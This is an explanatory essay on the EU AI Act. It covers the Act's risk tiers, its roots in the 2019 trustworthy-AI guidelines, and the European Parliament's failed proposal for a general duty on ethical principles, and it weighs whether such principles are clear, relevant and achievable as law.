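# Requiring AI systems to meet ethical principles under EU law, and whether such duties are clear, relevant and achievable

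## The EU AI Act and the principles behind it

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The EU adopted it in June 2024, amended it in July 2026, and is phasing it in until August 2028. The Act covers almost every field in which companies and public bodies use AI, from schools to border control, but it focuses mainly on a limited set of uses that lawmakers judged risky. Much of what it requires for those uses is based on non-binding ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote in 2019 for the European Commission, the EU's executive.

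### What the Act covers, and whom

The Act defines an "AI system" broadly, as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers, from the input it receives, how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This covers both a chatbot that runs on a large language model and a small machine-learning model that forecasts a shop's umbrella sales, so any duty on "all AI systems" applies to both. According to the text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy from the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Act does not cover systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, systems that exist solely for scientific research, or free and open-source systems unless someone puts them to one of the uses that the Act singles out.

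Most of the duties in the Act fall on providers and deployers. A provider is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for the system. A deployer is the person or body that uses the system in its work. In the European Commission's example of a tool that screens job applications, the developer is the provider and a bank that uses the tool is the deployer. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe at home is neither. The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people inside the EU use what their systems produce.

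The Act then sorts systems by how risky their uses are. The Commission usually draws this as a pyramid with four levels.

The Act's strictest rules ban nine practices. An employer may not, for example, use software that infers workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons such as checking whether a pilot is tired. The full list, on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, also includes social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and several uses of biometric data. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth took effect at the start of December 2026 and covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented, including so-called nudification apps.

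Most of the Act's requirements apply to the high-risk tier, which sits below the bans. CV-sorting software is the standard example. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, or a safety component of one, as with the AI in a surgical robot. Or its use may be listed in an annex to the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Classification depends on the purpose the provider intends for the system. The same text-ranking software could be high-risk if a vendor sells it to rank job applicants but unregulated by the Act if it is sold to rank recipes.

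A provider whose system is listed in the annex can still avoid the high-risk requirements if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database. Smuha (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, objects that this exemption undoes the legal certainty that a fixed list was supposed to give. It is hard to disagree, because the provider has the most to gain from the exemption and decides, at least at first, whether it applies.

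Articles 9 to 15 set out the requirements for systems that stay in the tier. They cover risk management, the quality of training and test data, technical documentation, automatic logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the hiring example, the developer will have to show that its tool meets all of these requirements before selling it, then keep monitoring it and report serious incidents. The bank will have to follow the instructions for use, assign a suitably equipped person to oversee the tool, and tell applicants that it uses such a system in decisions about them. An applicant can ask the bank to explain a resulting decision that has legal effects for them.

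None of this is binding yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply to the uses listed in the annex from 2 December 2027 and to AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules to these dates, partly because the technical standards that providers were meant to rely on were late.

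The third level consists of transparency duties. The provider of a customer-service chatbot, for example, must design it so that people learn they are talking to a machine, unless that is already obvious. Providers must also mark deep fakes and other synthetic content in a form that software can detect. These duties can apply in addition to the high-risk requirements, so one system can fall under two levels of the pyramid.

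All other AI systems, which are the majority, make up the bottom level. Unlocking a phone with one's face is an example. The Act encourages providers of these systems to sign voluntary codes of conduct but imposes almost no duties on them, though other laws, such as those on data protection, still apply. The one small exception is a duty that covers every provider and deployer. As first written, it required them to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. In 2026, before the Act was fully in application, lawmakers weakened this universal duty to one of taking measures that support AI literacy. They said that a stringent obligation would not suit every type of provider and deployer, and that it weighed particularly on small firms.

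The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can competently do many different tasks and be built into many different systems. The large language models behind today's chatbots are an example. The pyramid does not suit these models well because it classifies systems by intended purpose, and they have no single purpose. The Act instead requires their providers to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with large-scale cyberattacks or biological weapons. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The Commission can add models below this threshold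 to the group and, at a provider's request, remove models above it. Smuha calls the threshold rather arbitrary, since models below it can pose systemic risks too.

### The 2019 guidelines

When the Commission published its first AI strategy in 2018, it did not want a new law. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, had only just taken effect, and policymakers were reluctant to suggest that it was already out of date. Technology companies were also publishing their own ethical codes and warning that regulation would leave Europe further behind the United States and China. Smuha describes what followed as a compromise with these pressures. The Commission convened a 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked it for voluntary ethics guidelines that would serve as best practice.

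There is some dispute about how independent the group was. Smuha says about half its members represented industry. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, put the share at two-thirds and report complaints from members that industry pressure made the group drop terms such as "red lines" from its recommendations.

The group released a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments on it, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. Its central idea was "trustworthy AI", meaning AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The summary on the page for the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) gives seven requirements that a system should meet to deserve the name:

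- Human agency and oversight: AI should help people make informed decisions, and people should be able to supervise it.
- Technical robustness and safety: a system should be accurate, reliable and secure, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: developers should respect privacy and look after the quality of the data and who has access to it.
- Transparency: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do, and they should get explanations that suit them.
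- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: a system should avoid unfair bias and be accessible to everyone, including people with disabilities.
- Societal and environmental well-being: AI should benefit all human beings, future generations included, and should be sustainable.
- Accountability: someone should answer for the system and its results, auditors should be able to examine it, and people should have a way to seek redress.

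Unlike legal requirements, the seven "requirements" did not bind AI systems or their makers. They are closer to principles, which set broad aims but leave open which acts would satisfy them. A developer who reads that unfair bias "must be avoided" still has to work out which differences between groups count as unfair, how to measure them, and how small they have to be.

To make the guidelines more practical, the High-Level Expert Group on AI included a list of questions for developers. It tested the list with more than 350 organisations from June to December 2019, using a survey and in-depth interviews. In July 2020 it published a revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a checklist and web tool that developers and deployers use to assess their own systems. To operationalise a principle means turning it into steps, measurements and thresholds that someone can check,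 and ALTAI did this only in part. *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) includes a disclaimer that the group's members do not guarantee that a system assessed with the list complies with the seven requirements, so an organisation could answer every question and still not know whether its system met them.

### Why the Commission turned to product law

In June 2019, two months after publishing its voluntary guidelines, the expert group recommended new legal safeguards and said that adherence to the guidelines should be mandatory for AI in the public sector. Within weeks Ursula von der Leyen, about to become President of the Commission, promised legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI. The European Parliament went further in October 2020 and sent the Commission a draft regulation on ethical principles for AI.

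The Commission instead modelled its 2021 bill, the *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, on the laws that the EU uses for toys, lifts and medical devices. One reason was that the EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and the Commission relied mainly on the power to make the internal market work. Some member states were already considering their own AI rules, and the Commission argued that differing national laws would obstruct trade and leave companies unsure which rules applied to them. Product-safety law exists to solve that problem. It also offered existing text to reuse, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius trace much of the bill's wording to a 2008 decision on the marketing of products. Finally, machinery and medical devices were already starting to contain AI, so manufacturers could check the AI as part of the checks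 they already carried out.

The Commission also considered cost. It compared several options, including mandatory requirements for all AI systems, whatever their risk. It preferred to impose requirements only on high-risk systems and leave the rest to voluntary codes of conduct, reasoning that this would put the burden where violations of safety or rights were likely and minimise compliance costs. Most respondents to its public consultation had also favoured risk-based rules over blanket regulation.

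In product-safety law of this type, legislators write "essential requirements", which specify the result a product must achieve but little about how to achieve it, and engineers supply the detail in technical standards. Under the EU's toy safety rules, for instance, there is one standard for trampolines and another for children's chemistry sets. Harmonised standards are those that a European standards body has written at the Commission's request. A manufacturer that follows the right one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities presume the product meets the requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer may instead interpret the law for itself, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that this is harder, more expensive and riskier, and they conclude that standardisation is "arguably where the real rule-making" will occur. Before selling the product, the manufacturer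 carries out a conformity assessment, often without any outside body, and then affixes the CE mark, which lets the product circulate throughout the EU. The AI Act applies the same scheme to a hiring tool.

The Commission described the requirements in its bill as derived from the 2019 guidelines, and for the most part the link is easy to see. Oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency each have an article among the requirements for high-risk systems. Accountability appears mainly as documentation and logging. Fairness has no article of its own and appears mainly as a duty to check data for bias. Societal and environmental well-being has no counterpart among these requirements, perhaps because it is the hardest of the seven principles to test on a single product before sale. Smuha makes the more general criticism that the Commission treated AI like a stand-alone product, such as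 a toy or a fertiliser, when the harm an AI system does often depends on the institution that uses it.

In 2023 the European Parliament tried to restore some of what this approach left out. It proposed an article on general principles that would have obliged everyone who makes or uses any AI system to make best efforts to follow six ethical principles. The final Act kept these principles only as guidance and as material for voluntary codes. Whether such duties could work as law depends on whether they are clear enough to obey, relevant to every kind of AI, from umbrella forecasts to hiring tools, and achievable for the people who build and use these systems.

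## The duty the European Parliament proposed and what became of it

The proposal started in the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, which advised the two committees in charge of the AI Act. In September 2022 the committee, with Axel Voss as its rapporteur (the member who steers a text through), proposed a new Article 4a, titled "General principles applicable to all AI systems". In the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022), the article begins "All AI operators shall respect" and defines six principles, which match all but one of the expert group's seven requirements of 2019.

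The proposal used "shall", which marks a binding duty in EU legislation, but the committee removed most of the duty's force a few lines later. Providers and users of high-risk systems would comply by meeting the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which they had to meet anyway. For all other systems, the committee "strongly encouraged" people to apply standards and codes of conduct voluntarily. A company that made umbrella-forecasting software would therefore have had a duty to respect the six principles but could choose what to do about them.

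The lead committees softened the opening. Under their wording, operators "shall make their best efforts" to follow the same six principles when they develop or use AI systems or foundation models. "Foundation model" was the Parliament's term for a model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks, much like the general-purpose AI model of the final Act. The wording appeared in the report that the European Parliament (2023) published on 22 May 2023. The full Parliament adopted it on 14 June, and the European Parliament (2024) later published the adopted text in the Official Journal. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an official summary, members passed the whole package of amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

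Despite its title, the article did not apply to quite everyone. The Parliament defined an "operator" as a provider, a deployer, or a company that represents a provider or imports or distributes its systems. This excluded people who use AI privately at home, most free and open-source components, and most research before a system's release. Importers counted as operators, but the article required little of them because they neither develop nor use the systems they import. The Parliament also worded the accompanying recital (one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) loosely, writing that "AI systems should make best efforts" to respect the principles, as though the software, rather than its operators, owed the duty.

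### Result, effort and aspiration

The change from "respect" to "best efforts" matters because lawyers treat a duty to reach a result differently from a duty to try. For example, a phone company's customer-service chatbot, which is well below the high-risk threshold, might handle fluent German well but often misunderstand people who are still learning the language. The part of the fairness principle that concerns equal access would be relevant here.

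Under a duty of result, a court would test the chatbot, and the phone company would be breaking the law for as long as learners got worse service, however much money and care it had put into the problem.

Under a best-efforts duty, the court would ask whether the company tested the chatbot on messages from learners, fixed the faults it could fix at a sensible cost, and passed the remaining customers to a human. If it did, the gap that remains is not a breach, but if it never checked, it is in breach even if the chatbot happens to serve everyone equally well.

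Under an aspiration, the company can announce that it cares about equal access, do nothing, and face no consequences under the AI Act.

A best-efforts duty therefore partly answers the complaint that ethical principles require the impossible, since nobody has to achieve what current technology cannot do. The duty also depends on a company's means, so a two-person start-up would have to do less than Google. However, the article did not define "best efforts", so it was unclear how much effort would be enough. A court would presumably have asked what a careful company with similar means would have done.

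The Act's universal duty on AI literacy is now roughly of this kind. The Legal Affairs Committee had placed it right after the general principles article in its proposal, and unlike that article, it became binding law. The 2026 amending law, reproduced online in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not require providers and deployers to "guarantee any specific level" of literacy in any individual. So lawmakers were willing to require effort from almost everyone who works with AI, at least when the effort was as familiar as staff training.

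### The six definitions

The definitions stayed the same from 2022 to 2023:

- Human agency and oversight: a system is a tool that "serves people" and respects their dignity and autonomy, and people can "appropriately" control and oversee it. The word "appropriately" leaves room for a spam filter to need far less watching than a tool that screens job applicants.
- Technical robustness and safety: operators minimise "unintended and unexpected harm". The system copes with problems and resists attempts by malicious outsiders to turn it to unlawful uses.
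- Privacy and data governance: the system complies with "existing privacy and data protection rules", which operators had to obey already. It also processes data of high "quality and integrity", which could go further, since it covers data that are not about people.
- Transparency: the system allows "appropriate traceability and explainability". People know when they are dealing with AI, users learn what it can and cannot do, and those it affects learn their rights.
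- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: operators include "diverse actors" and promote equal access, gender equality and cultural diversity. They also avoid discrimination and unfair bias, but only of the kinds "prohibited by Union or national law".
- Social and environmental well-being: operators develop and use AI in a "sustainable and environmentally friendly" way that benefits everyone, and they monitor its long-term effects on individuals, society and democracy.

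Parts of the proposed duty would have added very little, since companies already had to obey privacy law and avoid illegal discrimination. But promoting cultural diversity, or tracking a system's long-term effects on democracy, would have been new work for almost all of them.

Accountability, the expert group's seventh requirement, is missing from the article. In its 2022 recital, the Legal Affairs Committee wrote that it was building on the group's "seven key requirements", but its list of seven replaced accountability with the protection of fundamental rights. Accountability may have been left out because it concerns the people and organisations around a system, and the rest of the Act already dealt with them through documentation, supervision and fines. However, few of those rules applied to systems below the high-risk line, so the article called for effort towards six principles there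 without making anyone in particular answerable for them.

### How operators were to comply

The Parliament's 2023 text set out different ways to comply with the principles for different types of AI. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems would have complied through Articles 8 to 15 and their other duties under the Act. A hiring tool that met those requirements would have counted as following the principles, and any part of a principle that the requirements did not cover would have had no separate force. Providers of foundation models would have complied through Articles 28 to 28b, which included duties specific to such models.

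Operators of all other AI systems could apply the principles through the transparency duties for chatbots and synthetic content, where relevant, or by following harmonised standards, technical specifications or codes of conduct. The article was supposed to matter most for these systems, but it gave their makers the least guidance. An umbrella forecaster, for example, does not talk to people or produce deep fakes, so its maker would have had to look for a suitable standard or code.

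The Parliament's proposal would have required the Commission and a new AI Office to include the principles in their requests to the European standards bodies. Those bodies would have had to treat the principles as "outcome-based objectives", meaning results that a standard should help to bring about. But the standards bodies' duty covered only harmonised standards for high-risk systems, so they would not have had to write a standard that the maker of a lower-risk system, such as an umbrella forecaster, could use.

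### What legal force was left

The Parliament's list of ways to comply ended with the phrase "without creating new obligations under this Regulation", which is hard to reconcile with the "shall" one paragraph earlier. On a narrow reading, operators owed the best-efforts duty, and using a standard or code added no further obligations. On a broad reading, the article added no duty to those in the rest of the Act.

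The broad reading fits the text better, because the same paragraph refers to requirements that applied to high-risk systems and foundation models anyway. On that reading, the phone company would have owed its customers nothing under the article.

Even so, courts and authorities could have used the article to interpret other provisions. For example, a judge deciding whether a hiring tool's oversight measures were sufficient would have had a reason to require more, because the body of the law would have included a principle about dignity and autonomy. The instructions on standards were firmer, since they set out what named institutions had to do.

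The effect on complaints is harder to predict. The Parliament wanted to let people complain to a national authority if they thought an AI system relating to them infringed the Act. A customer of the phone company could have complained that the company had never tested the chatbot on language learners. The company would have replied that the article created no obligations, and the authority would have had to decide whether that was true.

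Under the enforcement rules of 2026, the AI Office, which is now part of the Commission, directly supervises certain systems, including most chatbots that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can fine their providers for infringing "any applicable provision" of the Act, according to the amendments on the Future of Life Institute's site. If the general principles article had survived and courts had read that phrase narrowly, a company such as OpenAI could in theory have been fined for not trying hard enough to be environmentally friendly.

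### Why supporters wanted it

In its recitals, the European Parliament added a condition to the Commission's statement that AI can benefit the economy and society, inserting "if developed in accordance with relevant general principles". It also argued that AI's impact on society and the need for public trust made it vital to develop the technology according to the EU's values.

The practical argument for the duty was that it would cover risky uses missing from the law's high-risk list, since any such list will miss some. The Parliament wanted to add decisions about eligibility for health and life insurance to the list, for example, but a tool that sets prices for car insurance would have stayed off it. An insurer using such a tool could still charge people more for living in a poor district, or for some other reason that has little to do with their driving. Under a best-efforts duty, the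 insurer would at least have had to check for this.

The Parliament's proposed high-risk rules gave it another reason to want a general duty. Under those rules, a system with a listed use would count as high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk of harm". A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would notify the national authority, which would have three months to object. The principles would still have applied to systems exempted in this way. The final Act has a comparable exemption, which providers apply themselves, but no general duty that covers the exempted systems.

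All of this depends on the article creating new obligations. If it created none, the car insurer would have been as free to skip the check as it is now. The Parliament seems to have wanted a duty broad enough to reassure the public without being strict enough to worry businesses, and it is doubtful that one text could do both. Critics also objected that several of the principles were pointless for many of the systems the article covered.

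### Recital 27 and Article 95

By December 2023 negotiators were working from the Commission's original bill, the Parliament's amendments and the position of the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets the three texts side by side. The 2024 law that resulted from the talks has no article on general principles.

Much of its text survived in Recital 27. A recital explains the reasons for a law and can help a court interpret its articles, but it cannot impose a duty. *Recital 27*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the official text, refers to "seven non-binding ethical principles". Accountability is back on the list, but it is the only principle without a definition. The other six definitions follow the Parliament's article almost word for word, with "shall be developed" changed to "are developed". Lawmakers attributed them to the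 expert group's guidelines, although the wording matches the Legal Affairs Committee's.

The rest of the recital is much weaker than the article it replaced. The principles "should be translated, when possible, in the design and use of AI models", and they "should in any case serve as a basis" for codes of conduct. The Parliament had wanted to instruct the standards bodies, but lawmakers now only encourage them, among other "stakeholders", to take the principles into account "as appropriate". The recital therefore makes equal access a goal for the phone company's chatbot rather than a requirement.

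Under another recital, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 7*, the rules for high-risk systems should take the 2019 guidelines into account, so a court can still consult the principles when one of those rules is unclear. However, a complaint based only on the principles has no article to rely on.

The binding duty in Article 95 falls on public bodies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 95*, the AI Office and the member states must encourage and facilitate voluntary codes of conduct, which any provider, deployer or association may write. A code can extend the high-risk requirements to other systems, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 165* shows that lawmakers expected companies to adapt those requirements to those systems' lower risk. Companies could do this using existing practices such as model cards, short documents that describe how a model works and its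 limits. A code can also cover matters that the high-risk requirements largely leave out, including energy-efficient training, diverse development teams and the effects of AI on vulnerable groups.

Article 95 is more practical than the Parliament's article in one respect, because it calls for "clear objectives and key performance indicators". If the phone company signed a code on equal access, the code should set a target, for example for the share of learners' questions the chatbot answers correctly.

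The current Article 4a is a narrow permission to process sensitive personal data, not the broad duty the Parliament proposed in 2023. The 2024 Act had no article with that number, and the Digital Omnibus added the current one in July 2026. It allows providers of high-risk systems to process "special categories of personal data", such as data on health or ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. Other providers and deployers may do the same under the same safeguards, but the article does not oblige them to look for bias. Commentary from 2022 and 2023 on the Parliament's "Article 4a" is about the general principles.

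### What codes and pledges have produced

It is unclear whether anyone had drawn up a code of conduct under Article 95 by late 2026. The most visible voluntary scheme is the AI Pact, through which the European Commission encourages organisations to prepare for the AI Act before it fully applies. The Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024) announced the first signatories on 25 September 2024. The news site Eunews (2024) reported that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed and that Meta, Apple and Mistral had not. The Commission has since counted more than 230 signatories, including Porsche and Palantir, but its list still does not include Meta, Apple or Mistral.

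Every signatory commits to adopting a strategy for governing its use of AI, identifying which of its systems are likely to be high-risk, and promoting AI literacy among its staff. More than half have added other pledges, for instance on human oversight or labelling deep fakes. None of the pledges is legally binding.

It is hard to tell what the pledges have achieved. The Commission invited signatories to report publicly on their progress at an event on 15 December 2025. It says that they "reached multiple milestones" and offers video testimonies from them. Lam (2026), who works for one of the organisations at the event, describes them in *AI Pact Marks First Anniversary* as "at the forefront of responsible AI development". These accounts may well be accurate, but they come from the scheme's organiser and its members. Such testimony can show that companies have set up committees and training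 courses, but it is poor evidence that any AI system has become safer or fairer.

The Pact also does little about the systems that the general principles article was meant to cover. Signatories pledge to prepare for the Act's binding duties, most of which concern high-risk systems. The phone company could sign, list its high-risk systems and train its staff without checking how well its chatbot serves language learners.

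Companies have a stronger reason to sign the Act's codes of practice, which are separate from the codes of conduct in Article 95. The code for general-purpose AI models is also voluntary, but independent experts prepared it to help companies comply with legal duties on safety, transparency and copyright, according to IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. In 2026 the European Commission invited companies to sign a similar code on AI-generated content, with a first deadline days before the Act's general application date of 2 August. Signing either code helps a company meet duties it has anyway, whereas a code under Article 95 offers much less to the maker of an umbrella forecaster, who has almost no duties under the Act.

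## Are the principles too vague to be law?

An obvious objection to the general principles article is that nobody could have known how to obey it. The word "vague" covers several problems, though, and some are much easier to fix than others. The Parliament's six principles contain at least four of them:

- Borderline cases: people should be aware when they "communicate or interact with an AI system". A customer typing to the phone company's chatbot clearly does so, and someone buying an umbrella in a shop that uses sales forecasts clearly does not. A customer who gets an email that a chatbot drafted and an employee skimmed is somewhere in between.
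- Several meanings: operators should work in a way that "includes diverse actors". The actors could be the programmers, the people they consult, or the people whose data trains the system.
- Missing detail: data should meet "high standards in terms of quality and integrity", but the Parliament named no standard and no acceptable error rate.
- Disagreement about values: AI should "benefit all human beings". Suppose a hiring tool saves an employer money and costs three recruiters their jobs. People can agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether the tool is a benefit.

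Guidelines or technical standards can supply missing detail, and a single definition of "actors" would remove the ambiguity. Guidance can reduce the number of unclear cases but rarely eliminates them. For example, if the Commission exempted emails that an employee had reviewed, companies would start arguing about what counts as a review.

More detail does not resolve disagreement about values in the same way, because whoever writes the detail has to take a side. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) separates the normative challenge of deciding which principles should count from the technical challenge of encoding them in a system. Engineers on a standards committee are well placed to encode principles, but they have no special claim to decide how much the recruiters' jobs matter. In a democracy, elected politicians normally decide that.

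Some vagueness is unavoidable, and the binding parts of the AI Act contain plenty of it. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) lists wording that can be true to a greater or lesser degree, such as "strictly necessary" in the article on banned practices. If vagueness alone disqualified a legal duty, much of the Act would be disqualified too.

### How clear a law has to be

A more careful version of the objection is that a legal duty must let people know what to do, and the six principles do not. Authorities would therefore enforce the principles arbitrarily, or companies would comply on paper and change nothing.

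EU law recognises the principle of legal certainty, which *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) defines as requiring that people be able to foresee the legal consequences of their actions. The United States has a similar vagueness doctrine, which *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) traces to the right to due process.

However, the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU but influences its judges, held in *Sunday Times v United Kingdom* (1979) that people need only be able to foresee the consequences of their actions "to a degree that is reasonable in the circumstances", with legal advice if necessary. It found the English law of contempt of court precise enough, although judges had built it up case by case. Google can afford legal advice more easily than a two-person start-up can.

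Legal theorists distinguish rules, whose content lawmakers fix in advance, from open standards, whose content courts and regulators work out later. (Open standards in this sense are unrelated to technical standards.) A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, while a duty to drive carefully is an open standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argued that a rule costs more to write, but an open standard costs more to apply because it has to be interpreted each time. A rule is therefore worth writing when the same situation comes up often. By that reasoning, it made sense for the AI Act to include a rule that chatbots must identify themselves. Lawmakers will not write a specific rule for systems that make umbrella forecasts, so any duty on the makers of those systems would have to be an open standard.

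Open standards can even be more predictable than rules. Braithwaite (2002) argued in *Rules and Principles* that this tends to happen in complex, fast-changing fields where a lot of money is at stake, because companies find ways around detailed rules. Some of the evidence came from nursing homes, where American inspectors worked from hundreds of specific rules and Australian inspectors used 31 broad standards, such as whether a home had a "homelike environment". The Australians' ratings were more consistent, because the Americans had too many rules to check and different inspectors checked different ones. Braithwaite thought that combining binding principles with non-binding rules would give even more certainty. The final AI Act instead combines binding requirements with non-binding principles.

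British financial regulation is a less encouraging example. From 2001 the Financial Services Authority had 11 short principles for firms, including a duty to treat customers fairly, and it could fine a firm for breaching a principle even if the firm had broken no detailed rule. In 2005 it fined Citigroup almost £14 million for breaching two of the principles in its bond trading. But Black (2008) warned in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* that such a system depends on trust between the regulator and firms, which the system cannot create by itself. After the financial crisis the regulator's chief executive, Hector Sants, said that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles".

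So a duty can be broad and still be law. It is harder to say whether these particular principles would have guided anyone, because they differ so much from one another.

### Where the principles repeat the law

The Parliament's draft mostly leaves open what operators should do where it goes beyond existing law. Its precise provisions mostly repeat that law.

The privacy part of the principle is the clearest case of repetition, since it only covers compliance with existing privacy law. It is as clear as the rules it refers to, but its purpose is hard to see. An employer that used a hiring tool in line with the GDPR would have had nothing more to do for privacy. Read on its own, a duty to make best efforts to comply is also weaker than a duty to comply, although the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, leaves existing obligations in force. The part of the fairness principle about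 bias that is already illegal has the same problem.

Repetition can also cause problems. In *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023), a position paper for the final negotiations, the Federation of German Industries, a lobby group, complained that the AI Act already overlapped with the GDPR and other laws and occasionally contradicted them. Restating a law inside another law gives courts a second text to interpret and may add a second authority to enforce it.

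Some of the draft's duties are both clear and new. Under the transparency principle, operators would inform users of a system's "capabilities and limitations". The maker of a system that forecasts umbrella sales could do this on one page, by stating how far its forecasts are usually off and warning that they are unreliable during street festivals. It could also meet much of the data-quality part by checking its sales records for missing weeks. A small company could understand both steps without a lawyer, and the Act would not otherwise have required either for such a system.

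Not everyone in industry objected either. Bitkom's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, welcomed the principles as values that "should be emphasised". The association may have been comfortable with them because it did not expect them to be burdensome. It described them as "not binding" but noted in the same sentence that providers "shall make their best efforts" to comply.

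### Social and environmental well-being

Social and environmental well-being is the hardest principle to defend against the charge of vagueness, because it covers three quite different tasks: being environmentally friendly, benefiting everyone, and monitoring long-term effects on individuals, society and democracy.

The environmental part is the most workable, since electricity use can be metered. Even so, the Parliament conceded in a recital that reliable information on AI's environmental impact was "limited", and it asked the Commission for a method of measuring that impact. Gailhofer, Führ and Gröger (2023) were more optimistic in *The European Parliament's amendments to the AI Act*, finding that methods for quantifying, logging and minimising energy and resource use were already established or in sight.

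But once the phone company knows how much electricity its chatbot uses, it still has to decide how much is too much. It could compare the figure with that of a smaller model or of the call centre that the chatbot replaced, and each comparison could give a different answer. Some of the damage AI causes would not be captured by measuring a system's own electricity use. Gailhofer and colleagues mention self-driving cars that circle the block while their owners shop, and farming systems that lead to overuse of nitrogen fertiliser. They also point out that environmental harm often comes from applications that seem harmless until very many people use them, so a single company might do nothing noticeably wrong.

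"Benefit all human beings" is worse. Taken literally, it rules out every hiring tool, because hiring tools help to turn people down. If it means that AI as a whole should be good for humanity, it is a reasonable aim for a government but gives a particular company no practical guidance. It could mean that a system should not exclude people without a good reason, which is sensible but duplicates the fairness principle. Or it could mean that the benefits should outweigh the harms, in which case the company has to decide whose losses count and how much. A best-efforts duty does not help, because the company still has to know what the goal is.

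What monitoring involves depends heavily on who does it. A social network could study whether its recommendation system affects how people get political news. The umbrella company would probably only write one sentence saying it had found no effect on democracy.

The Federation of German Industries objected to a similar duty on providers of foundation models, arguing that governments should define and evaluate risks to democracy. It wanted lawmakers to delete such duties or replace them with "precise, clearly delimited requirements". The argument is persuasive about defining the risks but less so about evaluating them, because the company running a system often has the data needed to study its effects.

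Gailhofer and colleagues, who are environmental experts, praised the Parliament for including well-being and read the principles as permanent "general obligations" on all operators. They still concluded that the principles gave no clear incentives, because no binding requirements backed them up outside the high-risk category. The industry federation wanted a very different law, but it also found the general wording inadequate.

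One option would be to cover the subject in other laws. Haataja and Bryson (2023), in *The European Parliament's AI Regulation*, argued that a product's obligation to be green or accessible should not depend on whether it contains AI. The industry federation also wanted to leave AI's energy footprint to environmental law. That would work well for electricity, because general rules can apply to any data centre, but it would do little about effects on democracy, where no equivalent body of law covers every product.

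### Do ethical principles change behaviour?

If a duty is so broad that almost every company arguably breaches it, an authority can choose whom to pursue. Haataja and Bryson had a similar concern about the Parliament's changes, mainly because of its looser test for high-risk systems. They warned of a law that authorities might use only against "a small number of hand-picked companies". A best-efforts duty lowers this risk somewhat, because a company can keep records of what it tried.

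Empty compliance looks like the bigger danger, and there is some evidence about it from voluntary ethics codes. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 situations involving an ethical decision. Some participants had seen the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, and others had not. The two groups' answers did not differ to a statistically significant degree.

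The study was small and its situations were hypothetical. Reading a code once before a questionnaire is also quite unlike working for years at a company that a regulator can fine. Still, the study is decent evidence that just giving developers a list of principles is unlikely to achieve much.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explained why lists of ethical principles might work better in medicine. Doctors share a basic aim, the patient's health, and have a long professional history, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and courts and professional bodies that hold them to account. AI developers mostly lack these things. Munn (2022) went further in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calling the principles meaningless because people dispute what they mean, isolated because the industry and its training largely ignore them, and toothless because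 nothing happens to companies that break them.

Lundgren (2023) replied to Munn with *In defense of ethical guidelines*. Whether to put the principles into law depends partly on which of Munn's charges is right. Law can supply penalties, which is a reason to use it if the main problem is that the principles are toothless. But penalties make things worse if the principles are meaningless, because companies would face fines without knowing how to avoid them.

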